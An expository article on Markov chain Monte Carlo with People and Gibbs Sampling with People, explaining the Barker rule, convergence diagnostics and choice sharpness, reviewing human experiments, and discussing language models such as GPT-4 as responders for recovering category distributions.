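# Using language models as the responder in sampling algorithms to recover what they represent

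## How a chain of choices can reveal a probability distribution

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too large or awkward to write down. The algorithm explores a space of possibilities in small steps, choosing at each step whether to move or stay put. The choice is partly random and normally follows a formula. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), the psychologists Sanborn and Griffiths had human volunteers make the choice instead, so that the possibilities the algorithm visited would form a sample of what each volunteer associated with a word such as "giraffe". In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths replaced the volunteers with OpenAI's GPT-4. The person or model making the choices is the *responder*, and the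 distribution that researchers estimate from the visited possibilities is the *recovered distribution*.

The method uses only the responder's choices, so it doesn't require stated probabilities or access to the responder's internals. Working without internal access matters for language models because many of the strongest are proprietary, and outsiders can see only their answers.

### What "representation" means here

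Zhu and colleagues use "representation" as cognitive psychologists do. A responder's representation of the colour of a strawberry is a probability distribution, p(x | c), the probability of colour x given object c. Each colour consists of a hue from 0 to 360, and a saturation and a lightness from 0 to 100. Strong reds get a lot of probability, pinks get some, and blues get almost none. People who study neural networks often use "representation" differently, to mean a pattern of activations, the numbers that pass between a network's artificial neurons as it processes an input.

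*Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010) has a slightly more general starting point, which is any non-negative function f(x) over a set of objects, such as how similar each object is to a category. Dividing f by its total over all objects turns it into a probability distribution. The paper acknowledges that the function it maps depends jointly on the stored category and the mental processes that turn it into a choice, so the function describes behaviour.

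Showing the responder every colour and collecting a rating for each would take too long. Whole-number codes give 361 × 101 × 101 colours, about 3.7 million, so a volunteer making one rating a second without sleeping would need six weeks. Colour has only three dimensions, and ten settings on each of nine dimensions already make a billion stimuli. Rating a random subset is faster but wasteful. Sanborn and Griffiths point out that when a category fills a small corner of a large space, most random test items are uninformative. A volunteer judging strawberry colours, for example, would mostly see colours that no strawberry has. A researcher wants a procedure that concentrates its questions in the regions of high probability without needing to know in advance where they are.

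### Markov chains and where they settle

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. Here a state is a stimulus, such as a particular colour. Each pair of states has a transition probability, which is the chance of moving from the first to the second in a single step.

When a very large number of copies of the same chain run side by side, the proportion of copies in each state usually changes after each step. Proportions that a step leaves unchanged are called a *stationary distribution*. Individual copies keep moving, but as many arrive at each state as leave it.

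If a chain on finitely many states is irreducible and aperiodic, it has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point. Irreducible means that the chain can get from any state to any other. Aperiodic means that the possible numbers of steps it can take to return to a state are not all multiples of some number greater than one. Biswas (2022), in *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains*, uses small examples to show why both conditions are necessary. If the states fall into two groups with no path between them, a chain that starts in one group stays there, so its long-run distribution depends on where it starts. A chain that switches between two states at every step has a stationary distribution that gives each state probability one half, but it doesn't approach that distribution from either state, because it is back where it began after every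 even number of steps.

MCMC uses this theorem to sample from a chosen distribution. The researcher builds a chain that has that distribution as its stationary distribution, runs the chain long enough, and treats the states it visits as samples.

### The Barker rule

One way to build such a chain splits each step in two. From the current state x the computer first picks a candidate x', by a rule known as the proposal distribution. Then comes a decision to accept x' as the next state or to keep x. Suppose the proposals are symmetric, so that the chance of proposing x' from x equals the chance of proposing x from x'. A. A. Barker, writing in 1965 about simulations of a plasma, accepted the candidate with probability

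A(x' | x) = p(x') / (p(x') + p(x)).

To see that p is then stationary, it is enough to check a condition called *detailed balance*: for every pair of states, the flow of probability from x to x' equals the flow back. If no pair gains or loses on balance, no state does either. The flow from x to x' is the share of copies at x, times the chance of proposing x', times the chance of accepting it. Writing q for the proposal probability, which is the same in both directions, the two flows are

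p(x) · q · p(x') / (p(x') + p(x)) and p(x') · q · p(x) / (p(x) + p(x')).

These are the same expression with the factors in a different order, so the flows match whatever p is.

The Barker rule also lets the researcher avoid an impractical sum. Suppose the responder has only relative strengths f(x), so that p(x) = f(x) / Z, where Z is the total of f over all 3.7 million colours. Z cancels when we put this into the rule, so the probability of choosing x' over x is f(x') / (f(x') + f(x)), which depends only on those two colours.

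Most statisticians would instead use the Metropolis rule, which always accepts a candidate at least as probable as the current state and accepts a less probable one with probability p(x') / p(x). The Barker rule is preferable here because the chance of ending up at x' is the same whether x' was the candidate or the current state. An experimenter can therefore show two colours without labels, in random order, and ask which is the better match. The Metropolis rule treats the candidate and the current state differently, so a responder could follow it only after being told which colour was which. Psychologists had also long used the Barker formula to describe how people choose between two things, and that coincidence led to the first experiments with people.

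### Three colours, worked through

Suppose a responder's idea of a strawberry includes only three colours: red with probability 0.6, pink with probability 0.3, and the green of an unripe berry with probability 0.1. At each step, the computer proposes one of the two colours other than the current one, each with probability 1/2. If the current colour is red and the computer proposes pink, the responder should switch with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3. The table gives the acceptance probability and the flow for each of the six possible switches. The flow is the probability of the starting colour times one half times the acceptance probability.

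| Move | Acceptance probability | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| red to pink | 1/3 | 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.1 |
| pink to red | 2/3 | 0.3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.1 |
| red to green | 1/7 | 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/7 ≈ 0.043 |
| green to red | 6/7 | 0.1 × 1/2 × 6/7 ≈ 0.043 |
| pink to green | 1/4 | 0.3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.0375 |
| green to pink | 3/4 | 0.1 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.0375 |

The flow between any two colours is equal in both directions, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is stationary. The chain can get from any colour to any other, and it can't get locked into a fixed cycle because the responder sometimes keeps the current colour. The theorem therefore applies, and no other distribution is stationary.

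If the chain starts at green, the least likely place, its chances of being at red, pink and green after one step are 0.43, 0.38 and 0.20. After two steps they are 0.54, 0.35 and 0.12, and after four, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10. If the responder held strengths of 12, 6 and 2 instead of probabilities, every number in the middle column would be the same.

### How long to run it, and how to tell

The early steps still depend on the starting point, so researchers discard them as *burn-in*, or warmup. For the three colours, a handful of steps is enough. For harder problems, nobody knows the right number beforehand. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (Margossian and Gelman, 2023) suggests discarding roughly half of each chain as a first guess.

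Even after burn-in, the states are not independent draws. Each one resembles the one before it, and the two are often identical because the chain keeps its current state when it rejects a proposal. This resemblance is called *autocorrelation*. It reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would estimate the quantity of interest equally well. In the three-colour chain, a thousand steps estimate the share of red about as precisely as 420 independent draws would. Margossian and Gelman's rule of thumb is that an effective sample size of 100 reduces the error in an average to a tenth of the distribution's standard deviation, and reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000.

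The Barker rule is also less efficient here than the Metropolis rule. *A fresh take on 'Barker dynamics' for MCMC* (2020) explains that the Metropolis rule gives the least variable averages for a given way of making proposals, because it moves as often as any valid rule can. According to *Barker's algorithm for Bayesian inference with intractable likelihoods* (2017), Barker's method is roughly half as good at worst. A thousand steps on the three colours would be about as informative as 710 independent draws under the Metropolis rule and 420 under Barker's, which is consistent with that limit.

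Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Gibbs Sampling with People* that very narrow proposals make a chain slow to find the distribution's peaks, while very wide ones make it hard to locate a peak precisely.

To check whether a chain has settled, the usual approach is to run several from scattered starting points and see whether they agree. The standard measure is R̂, pronounced "R-hat". In the simple version that Margossian and Gelman present, with N draws in each chain,

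R̂ = √((N − 1)/N + B/W),

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If every chain is covering the same ground, the averages nearly coincide, B is tiny, and R̂ is close to 1. For decades the customary limit was 1.1, and Zhu and colleagues used it for GPT-4. It is a generous limit. With long chains, an R̂ of 1.1 lets the chains' averages differ from one another with a standard deviation nearly half as large as the spread inside a chain. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, found that R̂ can dip below 1.1 well before convergence. They recommend 1.01 and at least four chains.

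Passing the check also doesn't prove much by itself. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one had only a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R̂ stayed well under 1.1 throughout. Chains can also agree because they all missed the same distant peak. *Post-Processing of MCMC* (2021) notes that existing diagnostics test conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for convergence. R̂ also compares chains only with each other, so it cannot show that the distribution they agree on is the one the responder holds. This limit matters more when the responder is a person or a model.

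### The Gibbs step

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and identifying one colour among 3.7 million takes about 22 bits. *Gibbs sampling* gets more information from each question. It redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others, so there is no candidate to accept or reject. With colours, the experimenter hides the hue, shows the saturation and lightness, and asks the responder to supply a hue for a strawberry. The experimenter then updates the colour with the new hue, hides the saturation and asks for that, and continues cycling through the three dimensions.

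Suppose there are only two hues and two levels of lightness, and the responder's distribution gives 0.5 to dark red, 0.2 to light red, 0.1 to dark green and 0.2 to light green. Dark colours then make up 0.6 of the total, so if the current colour is dark, the responder should answer "red" with probability 0.5 / 0.6, or 5/6. Redrawing the hue of every dark colour puts 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 at dark red, the same as before. The same holds for the other three colours, so the step leaves the distribution unchanged. In general, if the fixed dimensions already have their correct distribution and the responder draws the missing one from its correct conditional distribution, the whole combination also has the correct distribution. This reasoning depends on the answers about hue, saturation and lightness all coming from one joint distribution.

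The responder has to draw a hue from a distribution. If the responder always named the single best hue, the chain would move to a peak and stop there.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with *tokens*, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a letter. It uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The standard way to turn these scores into probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score divided by a number T, then divide each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

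T is the *temperature*. Zhu and colleagues set T = 1, at which the draw follows the probabilities the model learned in training. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between these probabilities, and higher ones flatten them. Suppose a model must reply with the letter A or B, and its learned probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. At T = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.1, at T = 2 they become about 0.63 and 0.37, and as T approaches zero the probability of A approaches 1. For a one-letter answer, sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. For an answer several tokens long, temperature acts on each token separately, and no such simple formula describes the whole answer.

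So a language model is built to choose its answers by chance, and each step of the chain needs only one draw. Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, so the probability of replying A becomes an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. Users cannot switch off the reasoning on Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's migration guide. LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models, lists any non-default temperature as an error for that model. Developers reported the same temperature restriction in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A researcher can still run a chain on such a model, since a chain needs only answers, but cannot adjust how random those answers are.

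### What the responder has to do

The proof above assumes that the responder follows the Barker rule or, in the Gibbs version, draws from the right conditional distribution. This requires *calibrated choices* and *stable answers*. The sampling algorithm doesn't guarantee either, so the probability of the letter A may be unrelated to strawberries.

The method needs calibrated choices, which occur in proportion to the probabilities the responder is supposed to hold. Asked whether red or green better matches a strawberry, a sensible responder says red every time. But if it holds red to be six times as probable as green, the method needs it to say green one time in seven. Sharper or noisier choices still produce a chain, but the chain settles on a different distribution. How well calibrated language models' choices are has to be tested by experiment.

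Answers are stable if their probabilities stay the same when the experimenter repeats the question, swaps the order of the options or rewords the question without changing its meaning. The theorem about stationary distributions assumes fixed transition probabilities, and a volunteer who gets bored or remembers the last trial breaks that assumption. A language model that receives each question in a fresh conversation has no record of the last trial, but its answers can still depend on the order of the options. For example, if a model always replies "A" and the computer shuffles which colour is option A, the model accepts every candidate with probability one half, and the three-colour chain settles on one third red, one third pink and one third green. Chains from different starting points would agree closely and R̂ would be near 1, but the recovered distribution would contain no information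 about strawberries.

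## People choosing between two stimuli

In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP), each trial shows a participant the chain's current state and a random variation on it, in shuffled positions. The participant picks whichever better fits a category such as "giraffe", and that choice becomes the next trial's current state. Participants answer a long series of these simple questions and don't need to know that there is a chain.

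Sanborn and Griffiths justified the assumption that these answers follow the Barker rule by working out how an ideal reasoner would handle the question.

### From a category question to the Barker rule

The participant hears that exactly one of two stimuli, x₁ and x₂, comes from category c. Under the first hypothesis, x₁ came from the category, which has distribution p(x | c), and x₂ came from some other source with distribution g(x). Under the second, it was the other way round. If the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the first one a probability of

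p(x₁ | c) g(x₂) / [p(x₁ | c) g(x₂) + p(x₂ | c) g(x₁)].

If the other source is equally likely to produce either stimulus, g cancels and leaves

p(x₁ | c) / [p(x₁ | c) + p(x₂ | c)].

This is the Barker rule with x₁ as the candidate. If x₁ is three times as probable under the category as x₂, the ideal reasoner assigns probability 3/4 to x₁ being the category member.

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by g(x₁)g(x₂) gives an exact Barker rule for the ratio p(x | c) / g(x), so the chain settles on a distribution proportional to that ratio, whatever the step size. Sanborn and Griffiths argue that g should roughly cancel even when it isn't flat, as long as it is smooth and the two stimuli are similar, but the error depends on how much g varies across the whole category. Suppose a participant assumes that the non-giraffes on the screen are mostly horses. Then g is high for short-necked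 figures, the chain spends less time on them, and the recovered giraffes have longer necks than the ones the participant has in mind.

### Why the choices have to be random

After forming a belief by Bayes' rule, the participant still has to choose each stimulus with the probability that they believe it is right. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it lowers accuracy. When one stimulus has a 6/7 chance of being right, always picking it succeeds 86% of the time, while matching succeeds only 76% of the time.

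People often match anyway. Sanborn and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which the formula fitted choices between two stimuli well, and many later models of categorization and perception use it. But the formula fits less well when there are more than two options, and motivated participants choose the better option more often than matching predicts.

Sanborn and colleagues also describe how matching can arise if people always choose the stimulus that seems better, but their impression of each one's log probability varies randomly from trial to trial. The choices follow the Barker rule if this noise has a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, and is the right size, though nothing guarantees that it will be the right size.

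To allow for other sizes, they raise each probability to a power γ, the *choice sharpness*:

probability of choosing x' = p(x' | c)^γ / [p(x' | c)^γ + p(x | c)^γ].

Matching corresponds to γ = 1. Halving the noise gives γ = 2, and doubling it gives γ = 1/2. The same detailed-balance argument shows that the chain settles on a distribution proportional to p(x | c)^γ. If a participant's distribution over strawberry colors is 60% red, 30% pink and 10% green, the chain recovers 78% red, 20% pink and 2% green with γ = 2, and 47%, 33% and 19% with γ = 1/2. For a Gaussian, the recovered standard deviation is the true one divided by √γ, so a participant with γ = 4 appears to have a category half as wide as the real one.

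The peaks stay in the same place and the stimuli keep the same order of probability. An experimenter who doesn't know γ can therefore learn what a typical giraffe looks like, but can't tell a narrow category from a decisive participant. If γ grows without limit, the chain only moves to more probable stimuli and ends up at a peak.

### Fish from a farm

Testing the method requires a category whose distribution the experimenter already knows, so Sanborn and Griffiths trained participants on one. Participants saw simple drawings of fish that differed only in height. Ocean fish were equally likely to be any height from 2.63 to 5.76 cm, while the heights of farm fish followed a Gaussian distribution. Participants first classified 120 fish, with feedback after each one. They then alternated between blocks of 60 chain trials and further training until each person had made 240 chain choices, 80 in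 each of three chains that started from different heights. The researchers discarded the first 20 steps of each chain.

Each of four groups learned a different farm, with a mean height of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. The analysis included 40 of the 50 recruits. The researchers dropped eight of the others because their chains never crossed, which was the test for convergence. The recovered means were close to the trained ones and differed clearly between the two levels (t = 7.36). The recovered standard deviations were less accurate and tended to be too large. Groups that had learned a wider distribution produced a wider one, but the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test (t = 2.01).

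A spread that is too large could mean that γ was below 1, or that participants couldn't see small differences in height precisely. Sanborn and colleagues favour the second explanation because of a companion experiment with a wider farm distribution, whose standard deviation was 3.9 mm. Imprecise perception should matter less there, and the recovered spread did not differ significantly from the trained one. They asked three groups, each of twelve people, a different question: which fish came from the farm, which was a better example of a farm fish, or which was more likely to have come from the farm. The mean and spread recovered from each group showed no significant error, although a modest error could easily go undetected in groups of twelve.

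This is good evidence that people's choices can move a chain to roughly the right region, but the test was favourable. The category had one dimension and one peak, and the ocean fish gave participants the flat alternative distribution that the derivation requires. Experimenters can't arrange such an alternative for natural categories such as giraffes.

A pilot of the fish experiment also exposed a problem with stability. All the training came at the start, and one participant's chains met and then drifted up and down together, as they would if the person's idea of a farm fish were changing. Mixing training with chain trials seemed to fix this. Some response habits do less damage. If a participant sometimes keeps the current stimulus without considering the candidate, every acceptance probability shrinks by the same factor, so the flows still balance and the chain only moves more slowly. When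 simulated participants instead took the new stimulus automatically on half the trials, the peaks stayed roughly in place but became wider.

### Giraffes, horses, cats and dogs

Sanborn and colleagues next tested categories that people had learned in everyday life. Eight participants judged rotating stick-figure animals with nine adjustable parameters, including neck length, head angle and tail length. Each participant spent one session on each of four animals (giraffe, horse, cat and dog) and made 999 choices per session, split among three chains. In a fifth session, they did a conventional task, labelling 1,000 random figures as one of the four animals. The experiment took each participant five to seven and a half hours.

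The researchers discarded the first 250 steps of every chain and averaged the rest, and most of the averages looked like the right animal. Giraffes stood out by the length and angle of their necks, horses by their long heads, and cats by their long tails and short heads. The categories also overlapped. On average, the region that held 95% of a participant's cats contained 14% of the dogs, while the region that held 95% of the dogs contained only 4% of the cats.

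Each animal's samples filled between 0.002% and 0.006% of the parameter space. A researcher collecting ratings of random figures would therefore find one inside a given animal's region about once in 17,000 to 50,000 attempts. The conventional session avoided this problem by using a much smaller range of figures, but only 0.4% of the chains' samples fell inside that range.

The accuracy of the recovered animals is harder to judge because there is no trained distribution to compare them with. Sanborn and colleagues asked 80 new people to choose between the average animal from the chains and the average from the labelling task. They chose the chains' giraffe 99% of the time, the horse 73% and the dog 69%, but the cat only 25%. The recovered distributions correctly predicted how participants had labelled the random figures 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is a weak result, although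 the labelled figures came from a region that the chains had hardly visited.

Without further assumptions, labelling can't recover a category's average, even in principle. For example, one pair of Gaussian categories might have means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, and another pair might have means of −2 and +2 and a variance of 2. A participant who matches probabilities would label each stimulus in the same proportions for both pairs. Labels show where one category gives way to another, but the chains were designed to recover the structure within each category.

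### Chains that get stuck

MCMCP is slow partly because each choice carries little information, as Harrison and colleagues point out. A choice between two stimuli carries at most one bit, and in practice it carries less. If participants accept only 20% of candidates, roughly as they did with the animals, each choice carries at most about 0.7 bits.

Small proposals also make it hard for a chain to move between separate peaks in a category. Red and green apples are both common, but a chain that moves in small steps has to pass through brownish apples to get from one to the other, and participants reject those. Sanborn and colleagues tried to solve this with occasional large jumps. In an experiment on apples, oranges and grapes, 80% of proposals were small changes, 10% chose a completely new shape and 10% chose a completely new colour. Eight participants made 2,001 choices for each fruit. They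 accepted as few as 2.5% of the candidates, and the chains still mixed poorly. The samples formed separate clusters, but simulations showed that three chains that had not converged could produce similar clusters from a category with a single peak. The experiment therefore couldn't establish whether people's category of apples has one peak or several.

### Sharing a chain between people

Another remedy is to divide a long chain among several people, each starting where the last one stopped. León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people*, repeated the fruit experiment with and without dividing the chains. Eight people each completed all 6,003 trials alone, in about three hours. Another 123 people worked for 15 minutes each, and it took about 15 of them to complete one set of 6,003 trials.

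The two designs produced similar fruit. Forty new participants rated samples from both as equally representative, apart from a slight advantage for the linked oranges. R̂, computed across all the parameters at once, averaged 1.34 for the linked chains and 1.89 for the others. This supports León-Villagrá and colleagues' conclusion that linking speeds up convergence, but both averages exceed even the generous limit of 1.1. Steps were so strongly correlated that a chain of 667 choices gave about as much information as 11 independent draws in either design, enough to estimate an average to within about a third of the category's standard deviation.

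The proof of convergence assumes one set of transition probabilities, but when several people are linked in one chain, these change whenever the next person has a different idea of what an apple is. León-Villagrá and colleagues also warn that a linked chain hides individual differences, which would matter most for groups such as young children, whose categories vary widely.

### Real photographs and words

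A computer can lengthen a stick figure's neck by a few per cent, but it has no comparable way to alter a word or an existing photograph. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo with people* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) replaced such small changes with steps on a network of similar items. A computer measures the similarity of every pair of items, links each item to some similar ones, and proposes a move along one of the links.

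The links must make the computer as likely to propose photograph B from A as A from B, because the Barker rule requires this symmetry. If A has six neighbours and B has three, the probabilities are 1/6 and 1/3. Hsu and colleagues therefore looked for the network with the greatest total similarity in which every link runs both ways and every item has the same number of neighbours. A poor measure of similarity slows the chain but doesn't change the distribution it converges to, provided that the chain can still reach every item. In two of the three experiments, one proposal in ten was a jump to a random item.

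The experiment on happy and sad faces used 1,271 photographs and 60 students, who made 400 chain choices each. Ten students in turn produced each chain of 1,000 steps. The experiment on the four seasons used 4,000 pictures from the web, which make almost eight million pairs, and ran three chains of 1,000 choices per season. These were too few choices to estimate each picture's probability, but they showed that the seasons had different mixtures of colours.

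They also ran chains on 160 words related to morality, with 400 choices per person and no linking. Self-described conservatives chose words about purity 41% of the time, compared with 21% for liberals, who chose words about fairness and harm more often. Earlier questionnaire research found broadly the same pattern, but with purity less dominant among conservatives.

### Comparison with reverse correlation

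Psychologists already had a popular method, *reverse correlation*, for picturing someone's idea of a face. As *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes it, a computer covers a face with random noise and makes a second version with the noise inverted. The participant picks the version that better fits a description, such as "threatening", and the result is the average of all the chosen images. The noise on each trial doesn't depend on earlier answers, so later trials don't focus on faces closer to the participant's idea. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* reports that published experiments have used between 390 and 20,000 trials.

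Three members of Hsu's team had compared reverse correlation with MCMCP in 2012, using happy and sad faces that a computer blended from patterns in the same photographs. Hsu and colleagues report that the average faces from the chains became representative of the two emotions sooner than those from reverse correlation. The later version with real photographs produced average happy faces that 40 raters scored more than a point higher on a nine-point scale of happiness, but the results for sad faces were mixed. These ratings are an imperfect measure of success because a chain should visit mildly happy faces as often as the participant's category includes them, and a method that found only extremely happy faces would score better.

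Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, made a similar comparison with more realistic images. They used a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and ran the chain on those numbers. Small changes to the numbers alter the picture in meaningful ways, whereas random changes to pixels mostly add speckle. Fifty people each made 64 choices about happy, sad, male and female faces. New participants consistently preferred the chains' average faces to those from a form of reverse correlation that used the same network, even when reverse correlation had twice as many trials.

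In a second experiment, 650 people made 41,600 choices about ten categories, including birds, bottles and landscapes. Peterson and colleagues then used the results to sort Flickr photographs into five categories at a time. Classifiers built from the chains were right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 26% to 30% for reverse correlation and 20% by chance.

### Letting a network choose the candidates

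A generative network can also help choose which stimuli to show. In *Exploring human representations of facial affect by integrating a deep generative model*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn directed proposals towards faces that were likely members of the category according to a network. Their chains for happy and sad faces converged for a single person in under 150 trials, whereas earlier work had pooled thousands of choices from many people. *Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect*, a follow-up with 90 participants, reports convergence in about ten minutes. *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect*, a report of preliminary results by Yan, Chater and colleagues (2024), makes the slightly more cautious claim that most of the guided chains converged within one session.

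The guidance changes what the chain recovers. Suppose the network, which Yan and colleagues call a *gatekeeper*, proposes stimulus x with probability G(x) regardless of the current state, and the participant still follows the Barker rule for p. Detailed balance then holds for the product p(x | c) G(x), so the samples reflect both the person's category and the network's proposals. If the gatekeeper proposes red 50% of the time, pink 40% and green 10%, the strawberry that was 60% red, 30% pink and 10% green comes out as 70%, 28% and 2%. Weighting each sample by 1/G(x) restores the original proportions.

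*PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) used this correction to recover how strongly each person expects each of seven emotions before seeing a face. Fifty-five people made 1,000 choices each, in sessions averaging an hour and a half. Some trials asked which of two faces better showed an emotion, and others asked which of two emotions better described a face. The researchers then tested the recovered expectations on 65 new faces that were ambiguous to an emotion-recognition network. The network alone predicted 24% of a person's answers, against 14% by chance. Combining the network with that person's expectations raised the figure to 37%, and predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people.

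Reweighting works only for stimuli that the chain has visited, so it cannot recover a kind of face that a participant considers sad if the gatekeeper never proposes it. If the gatekeeper almost never proposes that kind of face, the few samples of it receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

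## People adjusting one dimension at a time

Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP) uses human answers for the Gibbs step, so the experimenter doesn't need a rule for proposing candidates. Harrison and colleagues developed it in 2020 as a faster alternative to choices between two stimuli. In their colour experiment, the participant sees a word such as "strawberry", a patch of colour, and a slider that controls one dimension of the patch's colour, such as hue. The participant moves the slider until the colour best matches the word. The next trial keeps the chosen hue and connects the slider to another dimension. The slider is reversed on about half of the trials, so a habit of dragging it to the right doesn't push the chain towards high values.

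A hue slider has about 360 positions, so one answer can carry up to 8.5 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two colours. A single answer can also move the chain from blue to red.

Participants try to find the best position, but Gibbs sampling requires a random draw. Harrison and colleagues get the randomness from noise in people's judgements.

### Noisy judgements

Suppose position i on the slider has a fixed utility ℓᵢ, which measures how well the stimulus there meets the criterion. On each trial the participant perceives ℓᵢ + nᵢ for every position, where nᵢ is random noise, and chooses the position with the largest sum. Harrison and colleagues assume the noise is independent across positions and, as in the account of binary choices, has a Gumbel distribution. Its scale is 1/γ, where γ is the choice sharpness.

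Position i wins if every other position j has nⱼ < ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ + nᵢ. Gumbel noise with its peak at zero falls below a value t with probability exp(−e^(−γt)). For a given nᵢ, independence lets us multiply these probabilities over all the rival positions. Averaging the product over nᵢ then gives

P(choose i) = e^(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γℓⱼ).

This is a *softmax*, the same formula that converts a language model's scores into token probabilities, with γ in place of 1/T. Gaussian noise produces similar choices but doesn't give such a compact formula.

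For a category, the natural utility is the log probability, ℓ = log p(x | c), so e^(γℓ) equals p(x | c)^γ. The softmax probabilities along one dimension are then exactly the conditional probabilities, with the other two dimensions fixed, of a distribution over colours proportional to p(x | c)^γ. As with binary choices, the chain therefore settles on this distribution rather than on p(x | c) itself.

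This account also covers criteria that aren't based on a probability distribution, such as the pleasantness of a chord. The chain then visits each chord in proportion to e^(γℓ). Even for a category, utility may differ from log probability. One reviewer of Harrison and colleagues' paper pointed out that people consider tall trees more typical, although very tall trees are rare. Harrison and colleagues asked for the most likely colour, the best match and the most typical colour, and saw no systematic difference in the results, but colours may be an easy case.

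The assumption of independent noise is doubtful, because neighbouring positions on a slider look alike. For example, a slider might have two positions that show the same red, one that shows pink and one that shows green, with strengths of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At γ = 1, if each red position has its own independent noise, the participant chooses red 1.2/1.6 = 75% of the time. If both reds share the same noise, the participant chooses red 0.6/1.0 = 60% of the time. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could affect their derivation and leave modelling it to future work.

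### What γ does to the recovered distribution

The table adds two sharper participants to the earlier strawberry example. Each row shows the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 raised to the power γ and rescaled to sum to 1.

| γ | Red | Pink | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | almost 0 |

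The odds of red over pink are 2 to 1 at γ = 1, 32 to 1 at γ = 5 and 1,024 to 1 at γ = 10. As γ grows, the chain turns from a sampler into an optimiser, improving one dimension at a time until no single change helps. It finds the mode, which is red, but a few hundred steps at γ = 10 would probably include no green and might include no pink.

With more than one dimension, an optimiser can also get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. Suppose someone's idea of an apple is dark red with probability 0.5, light green with probability 0.3, and light red or dark green with probability 0.1 each. If the chain is at light green and the slider controls hue, a participant with γ = 1 switches to red one time in four. With γ = 4, the chance is 1 in 82. A participant with no noise never leaves light green, because changing either the hue or the lightness alone makes the apple less probable.

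As with binary choices, γ cannot be recovered from the chain's output. A participant with p = (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and γ = 1 sets the slider in the same proportions as one with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and γ = 2. Longer chains and repeated questions don't help, since every choice probability depends only on the product γℓ. The same problem affects any softmax model of choice. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data identify only the product, so researchers commonly set the scale to 1 and estimate the rest. Zhu and colleagues make the equivalent assumption when they equate the probability of a slider answer with the conditional probability, with no exponent. The width of the recovered distribution depends on this convention. Separating γ from ℓ would require outside information, such as a category whose true distribution the experimenter had taught the participant.

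### Averaging several answers

When a researcher cares more about the peak of the distribution than its spread, Harrison and colleagues collect several answers to the same slider question and pass their average to the next step. If the distribution is Gaussian, the average of ten independent answers has the same centre as a single answer and a tenth of the variance. Multiplying γ by ten would have the same effect, shrinking the recovered standard deviation to just under a third of its original value. Averaging more answers per step therefore moves the chain from sampling towards optimisation.

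An average can misrepresent answers that fall into separate groups. If half the participants make an apple red, at hue 0, and half make it green, at hue 120, the chain moves to hue 60, which is yellow. An alternative is to fit a smooth curve to the distribution of answers and pass on its highest point. Harrison and colleagues tried this with faces and found no improvement, apparently because the answers to each question usually formed a single cluster.

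### The colours of eight words

To compare the methods, Harrison and colleagues asked people for the colours of chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset, using the hue, saturation and lightness codes described earlier. One set of chains used binary choices, another used single slider answers, and a third used averages of ten slider answers. Each method had five chains per word, each starting from a random colour and running for 30 steps. The 422 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 57 made binary choices, 53 gave single slider answers, and 312 gave the slider answers that were averaged.

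Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched their words, on a scale from 1 to 4. The slider chains reached higher ratings than the binary chains, and did so sooner. Averaging raised the ratings further. Single slider answers still did better than binary choices after Harrison and colleagues allowed for the extra time a slider takes. Changing the size of the proposals made little difference to the binary chains. Combining ten people's binary choices at each step helped only slightly, since the combined answer is still one bit.

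A method scores well on these ratings, as on those of the happy faces, if it finds the peak. Harrison and colleagues therefore collected ratings of 4,000 random colours and compared them by eye with the hues from each method. The binary chains had extra peaks at the wrong hues, such as red for grass and blue for lemon.

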